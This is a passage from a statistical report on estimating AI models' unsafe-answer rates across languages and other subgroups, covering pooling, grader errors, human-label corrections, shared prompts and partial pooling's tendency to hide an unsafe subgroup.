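For groups of people, no published measure of spread can be used to calculate a reliable break-even sample size. A developer who pools adults and teenagers, or men and women, is assuming that the groups get similar results. A developer who pools languages can at least check the same assumption against the studies of languages.

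### Newer and safer models

There is only weak evidence that the gaps between languages are closing. If they were, evaluators could pool results with more confidence. In IndicSafe, the share of "safe" answers rose from 57% for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 79% for Llama 4, but the spread between languages stayed at about 12 points. The spread for Cohere's models grew slightly, from 13 points for Command R in 2024 to 14 for Command A in 2025.

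Newer models weren't always safer. Among the Anthropic and Google models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the safest configuration came from an older model and the least safe from a newer one. For OpenAI, the reverse was true. These were mostly the companies' smaller and cheaper models, and none of the studies includes a model as recent as Fable 5.1, so safety results for current flagship models may vary less between subgroups.

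Within a single model family, a lower failure rate can go with a much smaller spread across languages. Half of the Grok configurations reasoned before answering, and half answered directly. Those that answered directly were unsafe 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for those that reasoned first. English and Bengali had the highest and lowest rates in both groups, so the gap between them limits the standard deviation across the ten languages. For the reasoning configurations, the standard deviation is at most about 1.7 points, so the break-even sample size is at least about 270 prompts per language. For the configurations that answered directly, the break-even size could be as low as 26.

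This should happen generally as models get safer, even if some languages remain relatively worse than others. Suppose the spread between languages is always a fixed fraction c of the average failure rate p. Putting S = cp into the break-even formula gives

n = (1 − p)/(c²p)

When failures are rare, halving every language's failure rate roughly doubles the number of prompts needed before separate rates become more accurate.

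| Average failure rate | Spread is 25% of the average | 50% of the average | 100% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 21 | 5 |
| 5% | 304 | 76 | 19 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 396 | 99 |

The spread was about 25% of the average across the four languages in the Grok comparison and about 85% of the average across GPT-5.2's five benchmarks. If a future model had an average failure rate of 1% and the same relative spread across languages as in the Grok comparison, evaluators would need almost 1,600 prompts per language before separate rates had a lower total error than a pooled rate.

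Separate rates can be better even in small samples if one language is much worse than the rest. In the earlier example of six languages at 1% and a seventh at 15%, the spread is about 176% of the average, so separate rates did better than the pooled rate from about ten prompts per language. Pooling a small test of a very safe model therefore makes sense if the developer expects languages to differ evenly and moderately, but not if they suspect that safety training has failed in a single language.

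## Grading errors and shared prompts: when a gap is not what it seems

Another language model graded the responses behind most of the language gaps described so far. If the grader makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, a gap can appear even when the tested model is equally safe in all of them.

### How grading errors create a gap

A grader can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one, which is a false alarm. Suppose the true failure rate is θ, and the grader catches a share s of the failures and flags a share f of the safe responses. On average, the measured failure rate is

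θs + (1 − θ)f

The table applies this to two languages in which the tested model fails equally often.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of failures caught | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Real failures flagged, out of all responses | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| False alarms, out of all responses | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Measured failure rate | 7.6% | 17.3% |

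In language B, 84% of the flagged responses are safe, yet a reader would conclude that the model is more than twice as unsafe in that language. False alarms matter this much because failures are rare. When 97% of responses are safe, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more flags than the real failures do.

More prompts don't remove this bias, because the measured rates settle at 7.6% and 17.3% instead of 3%. The false gap is about 2.1 standard errors with 100 prompts in each language and 6.7 with 1,000, so a larger test makes it look more convincing. Evaluators who estimate the between-group variance to decide whether to pool would also mistake the grader's errors for real differences in safety.

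Missed failures can hide a real gap in the same way. If the model fails 10% of the time in a third language but the grader catches only half of those failures and has a 3% false-alarm rate, the measured failure rate is 7.7%, almost the same as in language A.

Real graders make errors like these. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the smaller version of an open safety classifier missed 9.5% of harmful content in English and less in every other language group, but its false alarms rose sharply in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. According to *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94% of unsafe prompts in their simplest form but also flagged 27% of the safe ones. When it graded responses, it raised almost no false alarms but caught only 44% of the unsafe responses.

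A more capable grader may not close the gap. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested how well five open moderation systems separate harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reporting only false alarms, because a system that rarely flags anything in a language raises few false alarms there, and its results can look fairest in the language where it performs worst.

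Evaluators therefore have to test a grader in each language they use it for. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, compared 13 graders in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. Tiny-Aya, a small multilingual model, came first on a Korean knowledge test but last at grading Korean prompts, so a high score on a knowledge test does not guarantee good grading in the same language. This makes some published figures hard to use. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) breaks results down by language only for a knowledge test, on which the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't directly assess how well the models classify content.

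High agreement with humans can be misleading too. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), graders of misinformation agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, with lower and more variable results in Igbo. The paper treats this as evidence that the graders are reliable. That may be fair when failures are common, but the grader in language B also agrees with humans on 85% of responses, and its measured failure rate is almost six times the true one. A grader that called every response safe would agree with humans 97% of the time and detect no failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same inflated agreement between graders that mostly answer "safe".

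Agreement between graders looks much weaker after a correction for chance. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu in which five graders covered 25 languages. Their average agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower in languages with little training data. Many researchers don't check their graders' reliability. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual settings or languages with little data and found that researchers widely relied on a single grader and tended to trust it too much. The safety institutes' joint exercise did compare its model grader with human experts, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that the largest discrepancies were in Japanese and Telugu.

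### Correcting the grader with human labels

Evaluators can measure a grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of the same kind of responses. Prediction-powered inference uses that sample to correct the grader's result:

corrected rate = grader's failure rate − grader's average error on the labeled sample

Suppose the grader flags 173 of 1,000 responses in language B as failures. People then label another 100 responses and find three failures, while the grader flags 17 of the same 100. The grader's failure rate is 14 points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate is 17.3% − 14% = 3.3%.

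This estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the human labels are right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the grader's expected failure rate, n is the number of responses labeled only by the grader, and m is the number with human labels. d is the share of responses on which the grader and the humans disagree, and b is the grader's bias, p − θ. Running the grader on more responses shrinks the first term, but only more human labels shrink the second.

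When failures are rare, the second term can be so large that the correction is worse than ignoring the grader. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, for 1,000 responses that the model graded and 100 that people labeled.

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader alone | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| Plain correction | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Human labels alone | 1.7 | 1.7 |
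| Correction with the best weight | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The plain correction removes the bias but adds noise, because the number of false alarms among 100 labeled responses varies a lot from sample to sample. If the false-alarm rate were only 1%, the typical error would fall to 1.3 points, and matching that without the grader would take about 180 human labels.

The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it:

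human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the n responses − grader's rate on the m responses)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best λ is about 0.32 in language A and 0.14 in language B. Evaluators have to estimate λ from the labels, so the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Arawjo developed a more stable way to choose λ for small samples, but it still requires at least 15 human labels.

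An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, rearranges the formula for the measured rate to get θ = (p − f)/(s − f). This requires an estimate of s, the share of failures caught, but 100 labeled responses contain only about three failures on which to base it. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the estimator has a higher variance than the plain correction.

All of these methods treat human verdicts as correct, but people make mistakes too. In *BabelSafe*, human annotators agreed with the benchmark's own labels 81.6% of the time on average. If reviewers in one language are stricter than those in another, the corrected rates will include that difference.

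### One correction for each language or one for all

Correcting grading errors separately for each language requires human labels in each. With 100 labels per language, seven languages need 700. In the grid of 112 cells, even 15 labels per cell would come to 1,680, more than the 1,400 responses in the whole test, so people might as well grade every response.

Evaluators could save labels by estimating the grader's average error once and subtracting it from each language's result. With equal samples from languages A and B, the average error is 9.4 points. Subtracting it gives −1.85% for A and 7.85% for B. The average over both languages is then correct, but the false gap between them is as wide as before.

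Deciding whether languages should share a correction is the same pooling problem, applied to the grader's errors instead of the model's failures. A shared correction has lower total error when the differences in the grader's bias between languages are smaller than the noise in each language's own correction. In this example, separate corrections are better once each language has about 19 labels. Evaluators can also correct each language separately and then smooth the corrected rates, which is a form of partial pooling.

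*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines shared corrections in comparisons between two models. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, the share of positive cases it catches minus its false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. Any mismatch in a shared correction is multiplied by 1/J, so a poor grader turns a small mismatch into a large error.

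In a test with biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. With a shared correction, the less accurate model came out ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. It also makes sense to measure J for each language before sharing a correction across languages.

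### Estimating how a group would judge

When the subgroups are groups of graders, there may be no single right verdict. Evaluators instead want to know, for example, what share of women would find a response harmful. If only two or three graders are women, a model's guess at that share may be more accurate than an estimate from their verdicts.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this on 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own rating of each comment, and the share of each group that found it toxic counted as the correct answer. Models had to estimate that share without seeing any ratings. Amin and colleagues then compared the models' errors with the errors from averaging the ratings of one to ten human annotators, drawn at random 1,000 times.

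For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. If a share q of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of k ratings has a variance of q(1 − q)/k. A model's estimate is more accurate than that average if its mean squared error is below this variance. Asking the same model again barely helps because it gives nearly the same answer, so the average of human ratings becomes more accurate than the model once there are enough raters.

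Matching four people isn't a demanding standard, though, because the average of four ratings has a standard error of 25 percentage points if half of all women find a comment toxic. The results for non-binary people are also less certain, because the "truth" for each comment comes from only 15 raters and can have a standard error of up to 13 points.

A model can be fairly accurate for every group and still miss the differences between them. A model that gave the same estimate for men and women would work just like a pooled rate. Amin and colleagues measured how well estimated differences between groups correlated with actual ones across comments. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views and 0.34 for the best model, which is too close to separate them. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the human estimators but only 0.05 to 0.08 for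 several models.

One model predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, but 89% did. The model's reasoning was that the comment doesn't target non-binary people.

Models can also make larger errors on narrower groups, though not always. On the DICES safety dataset, all 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latino women, but several did better when the group narrowed from young people to young men without a college education. A model estimate is most useful for the average view of a large group with very few judges. It is much weaker evidence that two groups disagree, which is usually the reason for splitting results by judge.

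### The same prompts in every language

Evaluators often translate one set of prompts into every language. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer in English is then more likely to draw one in Hindi too, so the estimated difference between the languages is more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

Score each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates in the two languages, and p₁₂ the share of prompts that fail in both. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so with n prompts the measured gap has a variance of

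[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)]/n

With different prompts in each language, the last term would be zero. With shared prompts it is usually positive, which lowers the variance. Suppose 500 translated prompts give these results:

| | Unsafe in Hindi | Safe in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 20 | 5 |
| Safe in English | 20 | 455 |

The failure rates are 5% in English and 8% in Hindi. The paired formula gives the three-point gap a standard error of 1.0 points and an interval from 1.1 to 4.9, which is evidence of a difference even though the two rates' Wilson intervals overlap (3.4% to 7.3% and 5.9% to 10.7%). Treating the samples as independent raises the standard error to 1.6 points and widens the interval to −0.1 to 6.1, which includes zero. Evaluators using different prompts in each language would need about 1,230 per language to match the paired formula's precision.

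Only the 25 prompts with different results in the two languages help show which language is less safe, and the model failed 20 of them in Hindi. If the model were equally safe in both languages, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

Much of what makes a prompt dangerous seems to carry over between languages. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each prompt's difficulty. Given one unsafe and one safe response, the model ranked the unsafe one as riskier 94% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for a language left out of the fitting.

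Shared prompts also weaken the case for pooling. Seven languages with 200 translated prompts each have only 200 distinct prompts between them, so averaging over languages removes less noise than it would with 1,400 different ones. If results in any two languages have a correlation of r, the condition for pooling to have the lower total error changes from S² < V to

S² < V(1 − r)

The break-even sample size shrinks by the same factor. In the English and Hindi example, r is about 0.6. If separate rates would need 400 unrelated prompts per language to break even, about 160 translated ones would be enough.

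Pairing doesn't correct grading errors, however. If the grader raises more false alarms in Hindi, using translated prompts will also make the estimate of the resulting false gap more precise. A bad translation can also make a prompt harmless or impossible to understand, so the two versions no longer test the same thing.

### Prompts from a few templates

Prompts can also depend on each other within a language. As discussed earlier in the correction for templates, several variants of one prompt carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Qiu drew 100 math problems in different ways and found that the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

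The usual intervals did not account for shared templates and stayed about the same width when there were fewer templates. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten. Results within a template had a correlation of about 0.74, so by the standard formula, the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. If results on safety prompts were as strongly correlated, a cell with 12 prompts from three templates would be equivalent to fewer than four independent prompts.

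Other shared sources matter much less. Coding tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Safety evaluators therefore have to estimate the correlation for their own prompts.

They can't do this reliably from a test with only a few sources. A common remedy is to resample whole sources instead of single prompts, but with tasks from two repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one repository, they never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other data. On the math problems, widening the intervals to account for that correlation restored coverage to 93–98%. For the coding tasks, published results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new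 test.

Templates can also create a gap between languages. If evaluators write English prompts from 50 templates and Hindi prompts from three, one template that the model handles badly can make Hindi look unsafe. Evaluators can remove much of this problem by using the same templates in both languages, calculating the difference for each template, and treating the templates, rather than the prompts, as the independent units.

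## Partial pooling: how it works and what tests have found

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, is a compromise between reporting a noisy rate for each subgroup and reporting one pooled rate for all of them. It moves each subgroup's own result toward the pooled rate, and moves it further when the subgroup has fewer prompts. Researchers have tried this on language models, speech recognition, hospital data and surveys, and it usually has a lower average error than separate estimates. But it can make an unsafe subgroup look much safer than it is.

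### The weight on a subgroup's own result

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 50 prompts in one subgroup, so the direct estimate is 10%. The pooled rate is 3%, and the true rates of the subgroups have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around it. The partially pooled estimate is

w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × pooled estimate

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Noise in the direct estimate adds w²V to the mean squared error, where V is the sampling variance. The gap between the subgroup's true rate and the pooled rate adds (1 − w)²S² on average, where S² is the between-group variance. The sum of the two is smallest when

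w = S²/(S² + V)

Here S² is 4 squared percentage points. At a failure rate of 3%, V is 0.03 × 0.97/50, or about 5.8 squared percentage points. The weight is 4/(4 + 5.8), or 0.41, and the estimate is 0.41 × 10% + 0.59 × 3%, or about 5.9%.

With this weight, the mean squared error averages S²V/(S² + V) over the subgroups, or 2.4 squared points. The average would be 5.8 for direct estimates and 4 for the pooled rate. The 2.4 figure assumes the evaluators know S² and the pooled rate, but in practice they have to estimate both.

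The weight also equals n/(n + n₀), where n is the number of prompts in the subgroup and n₀ is the break-even sample size, p(1 − p)/S². In this example n₀ is about 73, so partial pooling gives the same answer as adding 73 imaginary prompts with a 3% failure rate to the subgroup's real ones. The table shows how much these imaginary prompts affect the estimate when the observed failure rate is 10%.

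| Real prompts | Weight on the subgroup's own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 5.9% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 9.5% |

The calculation of V used the pooled rate of 3% rather than the subgroup's own 10%. With 10%, V would be 18 squared points and the estimate would drop to 4.3%. Using the subgroup's own rate causes a worse problem when the subgroup has no failures. V would be zero and the weight would be 1, so the formula would treat a clean result from a dozen prompts as certain.

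Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by estimating one variance from all the groups and dividing it by each group's size. With a shared variance, a cell with no failures in 12 prompts gets an estimate of 2.6% in the example above. Kawano and colleagues estimate the variance separately for each group and leave out any group whose sampled results are all the same. In their smallest samples, this excluded an average of 0.6 groups out of 34. In a safety test with a 3% failure rate and 12 prompts per cell, the same rule would exclude about 69% of the cells because they would have no failures.

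### From James–Stein to Fay–Herriot

In 1956, the statistician Charles Stein showed that estimating several unrelated quantities separately doesn't give the lowest total error. He and Willard James published a better formula in 1961. In the version that shrinks toward the average of G groups, each estimate is

average + [1 − (G − 3)V/Q] × (direct estimate − average)

where Q is the sum of the squared differences between the direct estimates and their average. Q/(G − 1) estimates S² + V, so with many groups the bracket is close to S²/(S² + V). The formula therefore finds the amount of shrinkage from the data. If the noise is normally distributed with a known, equal variance and there are at least four groups, its total expected squared error is lower than that of the direct estimates, whatever the true rates are. That guarantee doesn't cover each group. In the baseball example from Efron and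 Morris, shrinkage made the prediction for Roberto Clemente slightly worse.

The empirical Bayes approach derives the same weight differently. It assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, estimates the curve's center and width from the results, and then calculates the most plausible rate for each group.

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) point out in *SureMap* that the James–Stein formula, even in a version adapted to groups of different sizes, moves every group the same share of the way toward the average. This is a practical weakness, because a language with 12 prompts should move further than one with 500. Fay and Herriot solved this problem in 1979, when they estimated incomes in small places from census data. Their model gives each group its own V, and therefore its own weight.

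Survey statisticians call this field small area estimation. A national survey may have thousands of respondents but only a handful in any one town.

### What to pool toward

The overall rate is often a poor guess for a subgroup. If the previous version of a model often failed on self-harm prompts, the new version may do so too. Fay and Herriot's model can use such information in a regression that predicts a rate for each subgroup. Each subgroup's own result then moves toward its prediction instead of the overall rate. S² here measures how far the true rates are from the predictions, so a good predictor justifies more pooling and lowers the error.

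The prediction can matter more than the subgroup's own data. Suppose the regression predicts a 7% failure rate for the subgroup with 5 failures in 50 prompts, and true rates vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of only one percentage point. The weight on the subgroup's own result is then 0.07, and the estimate is 7.2% instead of 5.9%. If the evaluators are wrong about how accurate the predictions are, 50 prompts will do little to correct the mistake.

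Nested categories provide further information. For example, questions about opioids fall under illegal substances, which fall under dangerous activities. The nested model of Kawano and colleagues estimates a separate between-group variance at each level, so the estimate for opioids draws most on results from other drug topics and less on results from topics such as privacy. If the categories at some level hardly differ, the model estimates a variance near zero for that level.

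Each cell combines attributes, such as language and type of harm, that are crossed rather than nested. Khodak and colleagues model a cell's rate as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the particular combination. Suppose the overall failure rate is 5%, Hindi adds one percentage point and self-harm adds three. The estimate from a small sample of Hindi self-harm prompts then moves toward 9% rather than 5%. In a test on census data, the overall and single-attribute effects produced most of the improvement, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

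Adding up separate effects works less well when a failure comes from a combination of factors. The joint testing exercise by the national safety institutes found that the size and direction of language gaps depended on the type of harm. If a model handles Hindi well and self-harm well but fails on Hindi prompts about self-harm, the sum will predict a low failure rate for that combination. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model of accuracy across languages, with separate terms for model-language and benchmark-language combinations. Evaluators could use similar terms to estimate how much variation a simple sum would miss.

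A model with predictors can also estimate results for a subgroup that has none. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested this with a Korean survey of media use. The survey covered 14 groups defined by sex and age, and Kim removed one group at a time and tried to estimate its answers. One source of information was responses that language models had written in the role of Korean residents.

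When Kim used one model's responses as a fixed starting guess for the missing group, the average error stayed at 14.4 percentage points whether the survey had 50 or 800 real respondents in total, because data from the other groups couldn't correct the guess. With 50 respondents, partial pooling without the artificial responses had an error of 11.1 points. Adding the artificial responses as a predictor lowered this to 10.3 or 8.3 points, depending on which model wrote them, because the weight given to them now depended on data from the other groups. Kim added this last comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned ones.

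### Tests of accuracy

In the benchmark experiment described earlier, Fogliato and colleagues used a form of partial pooling that moves each topic's direct estimate toward a regression prediction. On multiple-choice benchmarks, its mean squared error averaged 30% below that of direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone. Direct estimates would need about 43% more questions to reach the same error.

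Partial pooling did worse than direct estimates on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics have many questions. Its mean squared error was 60% higher, though both errors were small. Evaluators with plenty of prompts in each subgroup have little to gain from partial pooling, and a bad prediction can still make their estimates somewhat less accurate.

Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods on an algorithm that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 admissions and estimated six performance measures for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Their own method is a regression with a term for every attribute and every full combination of attributes, plus a penalty that pulls the terms toward zero. James–Stein, empirical Bayes and this regression were all much more accurate than direct estimates,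 especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three did about equally well, so Herlihy and colleagues suggest choosing the easiest to use.

The same test included an earlier form of partial pooling from *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021). This method models the scores a predictor gives to people in each group, then calculates performance from that model. It was less accurate than the other three, and its intervals missed the true values too often. Miller and colleagues had recommended checking the model on held-out data and going back to direct estimates if no version fits well.

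The tests by Khodak and colleagues included a speech recognition system and a language model that guessed people's incomes. On the hospital and income data, their method beat direct estimates, full pooling, a James–Stein estimate and the regression from Herlihy and colleagues. On the speech data, it did about as well as James–Stein. Full pooling did best on the speech data when samples were extremely small, but it fell behind when they were slightly larger.

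They also considered the case where several customers each test the same AI system on their own data. In their example, an income predictor trained in California was used in 50 other states and territories. Combining group averages from all of them roughly halved the error for a typical state compared with direct estimates, and improved the results for all but two. The method needs only each customer's group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the noise, so customers don't have to share individual records. Developers and outside evaluators could share safety results in the same way, as long as they grade responses by similar standards.

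Kawano and colleagues measured the effects of pooling and of good predictors separately. They used the answers of Microsoft's phi-4 to 9,324 benchmark questions to calculate its true accuracy on each of 34 task types. Then they drew 100 samples, each with a tenth of the questions (about 27 per task type), and estimated accuracy from each sample. Their best predictor was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) as they added components one at a time.

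| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 8.2 |
| Pooling toward the overall average | 8.0 |
| Also adjusting each type's own result for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 7.2 |
| Also pooling toward the accuracy predicted from each type's average difficulty | 6.1 |
| Also using nested categories | 5.9 |

Pooling alone barely helped. The full method had 47% less mean squared error than direct estimates and was almost as accurate as direct estimates from twice as many questions. The adjustment in the third row is a form of prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting a grader.

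Weaker predictors helped less. When the predictor was one earlier model's answers instead of the average over many models, the lowest error was 7.0 or 7.2 points, depending on the model. These two models predicted phi-4's answers to individual questions about equally well, but one model's averages were much more useful for predicting results on whole task types. A predictor that works well on single prompts can therefore predict differences between subgroups poorly.

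Pooling alone probably gained little because phi-4's accuracy varied so much between task types. When S² is much larger than V, each group's estimate depends almost entirely on its own result. Safety failure rates of a few percent may vary less between groups. In the example with a pooled rate of 3%, pooling alone would more than halve the mean squared error, provided the standard deviation really is 2 points.

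In the planned part of the survey comparison, Kim tested ten methods with 50 to 800 respondents. Partial pooling with 100 respondents was about as accurate as direct estimates with 384. Kim had predicted that direct estimates would become as accurate as partial pooling between 200 and 400 respondents, but they were still less accurate at 800.

None of these tests measured how often a model gives harmful answers. Fogliato and colleagues measured accuracy, including on Toxigen, a dataset that tests whether a model can recognize toxic language. Herlihy and colleagues and Khodak and colleagues measured errors in prediction and speech recognition. Kawano and colleagues measured accuracy and user satisfaction, and Kim measured media use.

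Safety results differ from most of these because failures are rare. Partial pooling usually treats the noise in each direct estimate as normally distributed, and Kawano and colleagues warn that this approximation is least accurate in the smallest groups. They also suggest that pooling may be more valuable for rare outcomes, because direct estimates of them are even less precise. Both effects could be real, and only a test on a large set of safety results could show which is larger.

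### Choosing a method, and samples that are not random

Evaluators can't know in advance which predictors will help, and they don't have the true rates to check against. Kawano and colleagues developed a way to compare methods using only the sample. They split each group's results into five parts, apply a method to four of them, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth. They repeat this until they have used each part as the check.

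The fifth part is itself a small sample, so a simple comparison counts its noise as error in the method. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction that removes this noise. They tried it on satisfaction ratings from PRISM, divided into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation, with about 108 sampled ratings in each.

| Way of checking | True error of the chosen method (points on a 100-point scale) | Reported error compared with true error |
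|---|---|---|
| Five parts, corrected | 1.54 | 1.07 times |
| Five parts, uncorrected | 1.53 | 4.00 times |
| Half the sample held out | 1.56 | 2.59 times |
| A fifth of the sample held out | 1.68 | 3.54 times |

Direct estimates had an error of 2.5 points. The uncorrected comparison picked a method just as well as the corrected one, but its reported error made the estimates look four times worse than they were. The check was also useful because the most elaborate method wasn't always the best. Nested categories helped when the only predictor was a score from an AI judge, but they made the estimates worse once Kawano and colleagues added details such as the length of each response.

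With 12 prompts in a cell, each of the five parts would contain only two or three. The comparison could still show which method works best over the whole table, but not whether that method suits a particular cell.

All of this depends on a random sample. To show what happens without one, Kawano and colleagues made their sample about twice as likely to include a response users had rejected as one they had chosen, then analyzed the ratings as if the sample were random. Estimated satisfaction was too low, and larger samples didn't remove the error. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value less often.

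The same thing would happen if evaluators estimated failure rates from conversations that users had reported or that a filter had flagged. Partial pooling would make the results look more precise without making them less biased. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend random sampling in which every item has a known chance of selection. Developers can sample logs of real conversations this way.

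### When a subgroup really is unsafe

The most serious objection to partial pooling is that it makes a group for which a system is truly unsafe look more like the others. Herlihy and colleagues saw this in data on five commercial speech recognition systems, which made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. Their method moved the estimates for both groups toward the average. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward smaller differences between groups and could make a system look fairer than it is.

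Partial pooling can pull a small cell's estimate far below its true failure rate. The grid of 112 cells has 12 prompts per cell, a pooled rate of 3% and a between-group standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the model's true failure rate in one cell is 20%, the partially pooled estimate for that cell will average 5.4%. Three failures in 12 prompts would give an estimate of 6.1%. If a developer blocks a release whenever a partially pooled estimate exceeds 10%, the model must fail at least seven of the cell's 12 prompts to be blocked. With a true failure rate of 20%, that happens in about 0.4% of tests.

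But if a group is only moderately worse than the rest, partial pooling may estimate its failure rate more accurately than its own data would. In the earlier example with 100 prompts per language, six languages have a failure rate of 2.5% and a seventh has 6%. The table gives the mean squared errors in squared percentage points, assuming the evaluators know the between-group variance.

| | Direct | Pooled | Partially pooled |
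|---|---|---|---|
| Each 2.5% language | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The 6% language | 5.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Total over seven languages | 20.3 | 13.4 | 9.4 |

Partial pooling has the lowest total error here, and it is the most accurate method even for the 6% language, because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. But its estimate for that language averages only about 4.1%, which makes the model look safer in that language than it is.

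Kim also found that partial pooling reduced the largest errors. The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged over 200 samples.

| | 50 respondents | 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, direct | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Average error, partially pooled | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Largest error in any group, direct | 78.2 | 27.1 |
| Largest error in any group, partially pooled | 38.9 | 19.5 |

This only partly answers the objection. With 50 respondents in 14 groups, some groups have one or two people, and the largest errors in the direct estimates probably come from those groups rather than from the ones with the most unusual habits. Partial pooling is very good at removing errors caused by small samples, but the comparison doesn't show how well it works for a group that differs greatly from the rest.

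The evidence closest to safety evaluation comes from drug trials. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) reanalyzed serious side effects in about 20 groups of patients from several studies, using a method that pools mainly among similar groups. The paper argues that this made the rates more stable "without masking real signals", because rates that stay high after shrinkage are better supported. That is a good reason to take a high partially pooled rate seriously, but a low one isn't necessarily reassuring. Nobody knows the true rates in these studies, so the reanalysis can't show how many real problems the method hid.

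Partial pooling can also turn a lack of evidence into an apparent finding of no problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether truncation affected evaluation results in nine cells. Analyzed separately, six cells showed no meaningful effect and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine showed no meaningful effect. This is reasonable if the nine cells are alike. But if a safety report uses partial pooling to conclude that there is no problem in some languages, readers should know that the evidence came partly from other languages.

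Much of the excess shrinkage comes from assuming that subgroups' true failure rates follow a bell curve. If the curve is centered on 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 20% failure rate is 8.5 standard deviations above the average. The model gives such a rate almost no probability, so it discounts the subgroup's failures as chance. A model that allows for more extreme rates will shrink extreme results less, as Pericchi and Pérez argued about Clemente.

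Extreme groups can also distort the estimates for ordinary ones. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) proves that bad data from even a small share of hospitals can push the results of the standard bell-curve model arbitrarily far from the truth. In a simulation with severe contamination, the standard model's intervals for the unaffected hospitals never contained the true value, while a more robust model's intervals contained it 94% to 98% of the time. Failure rates can't exceed 100%, so the distortion in a safety test has a limit. But one very unsafe language would still raise both the pooled rate and the estimated spread between languages, so the other languages would gain less from pooling.

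None of these changes can make 12 prompts informative. A developer should still retest a cell with three failures in 12, whatever its partially pooled estimate, so a rule for flagging problems should use the original counts.

### When there are only a few groups

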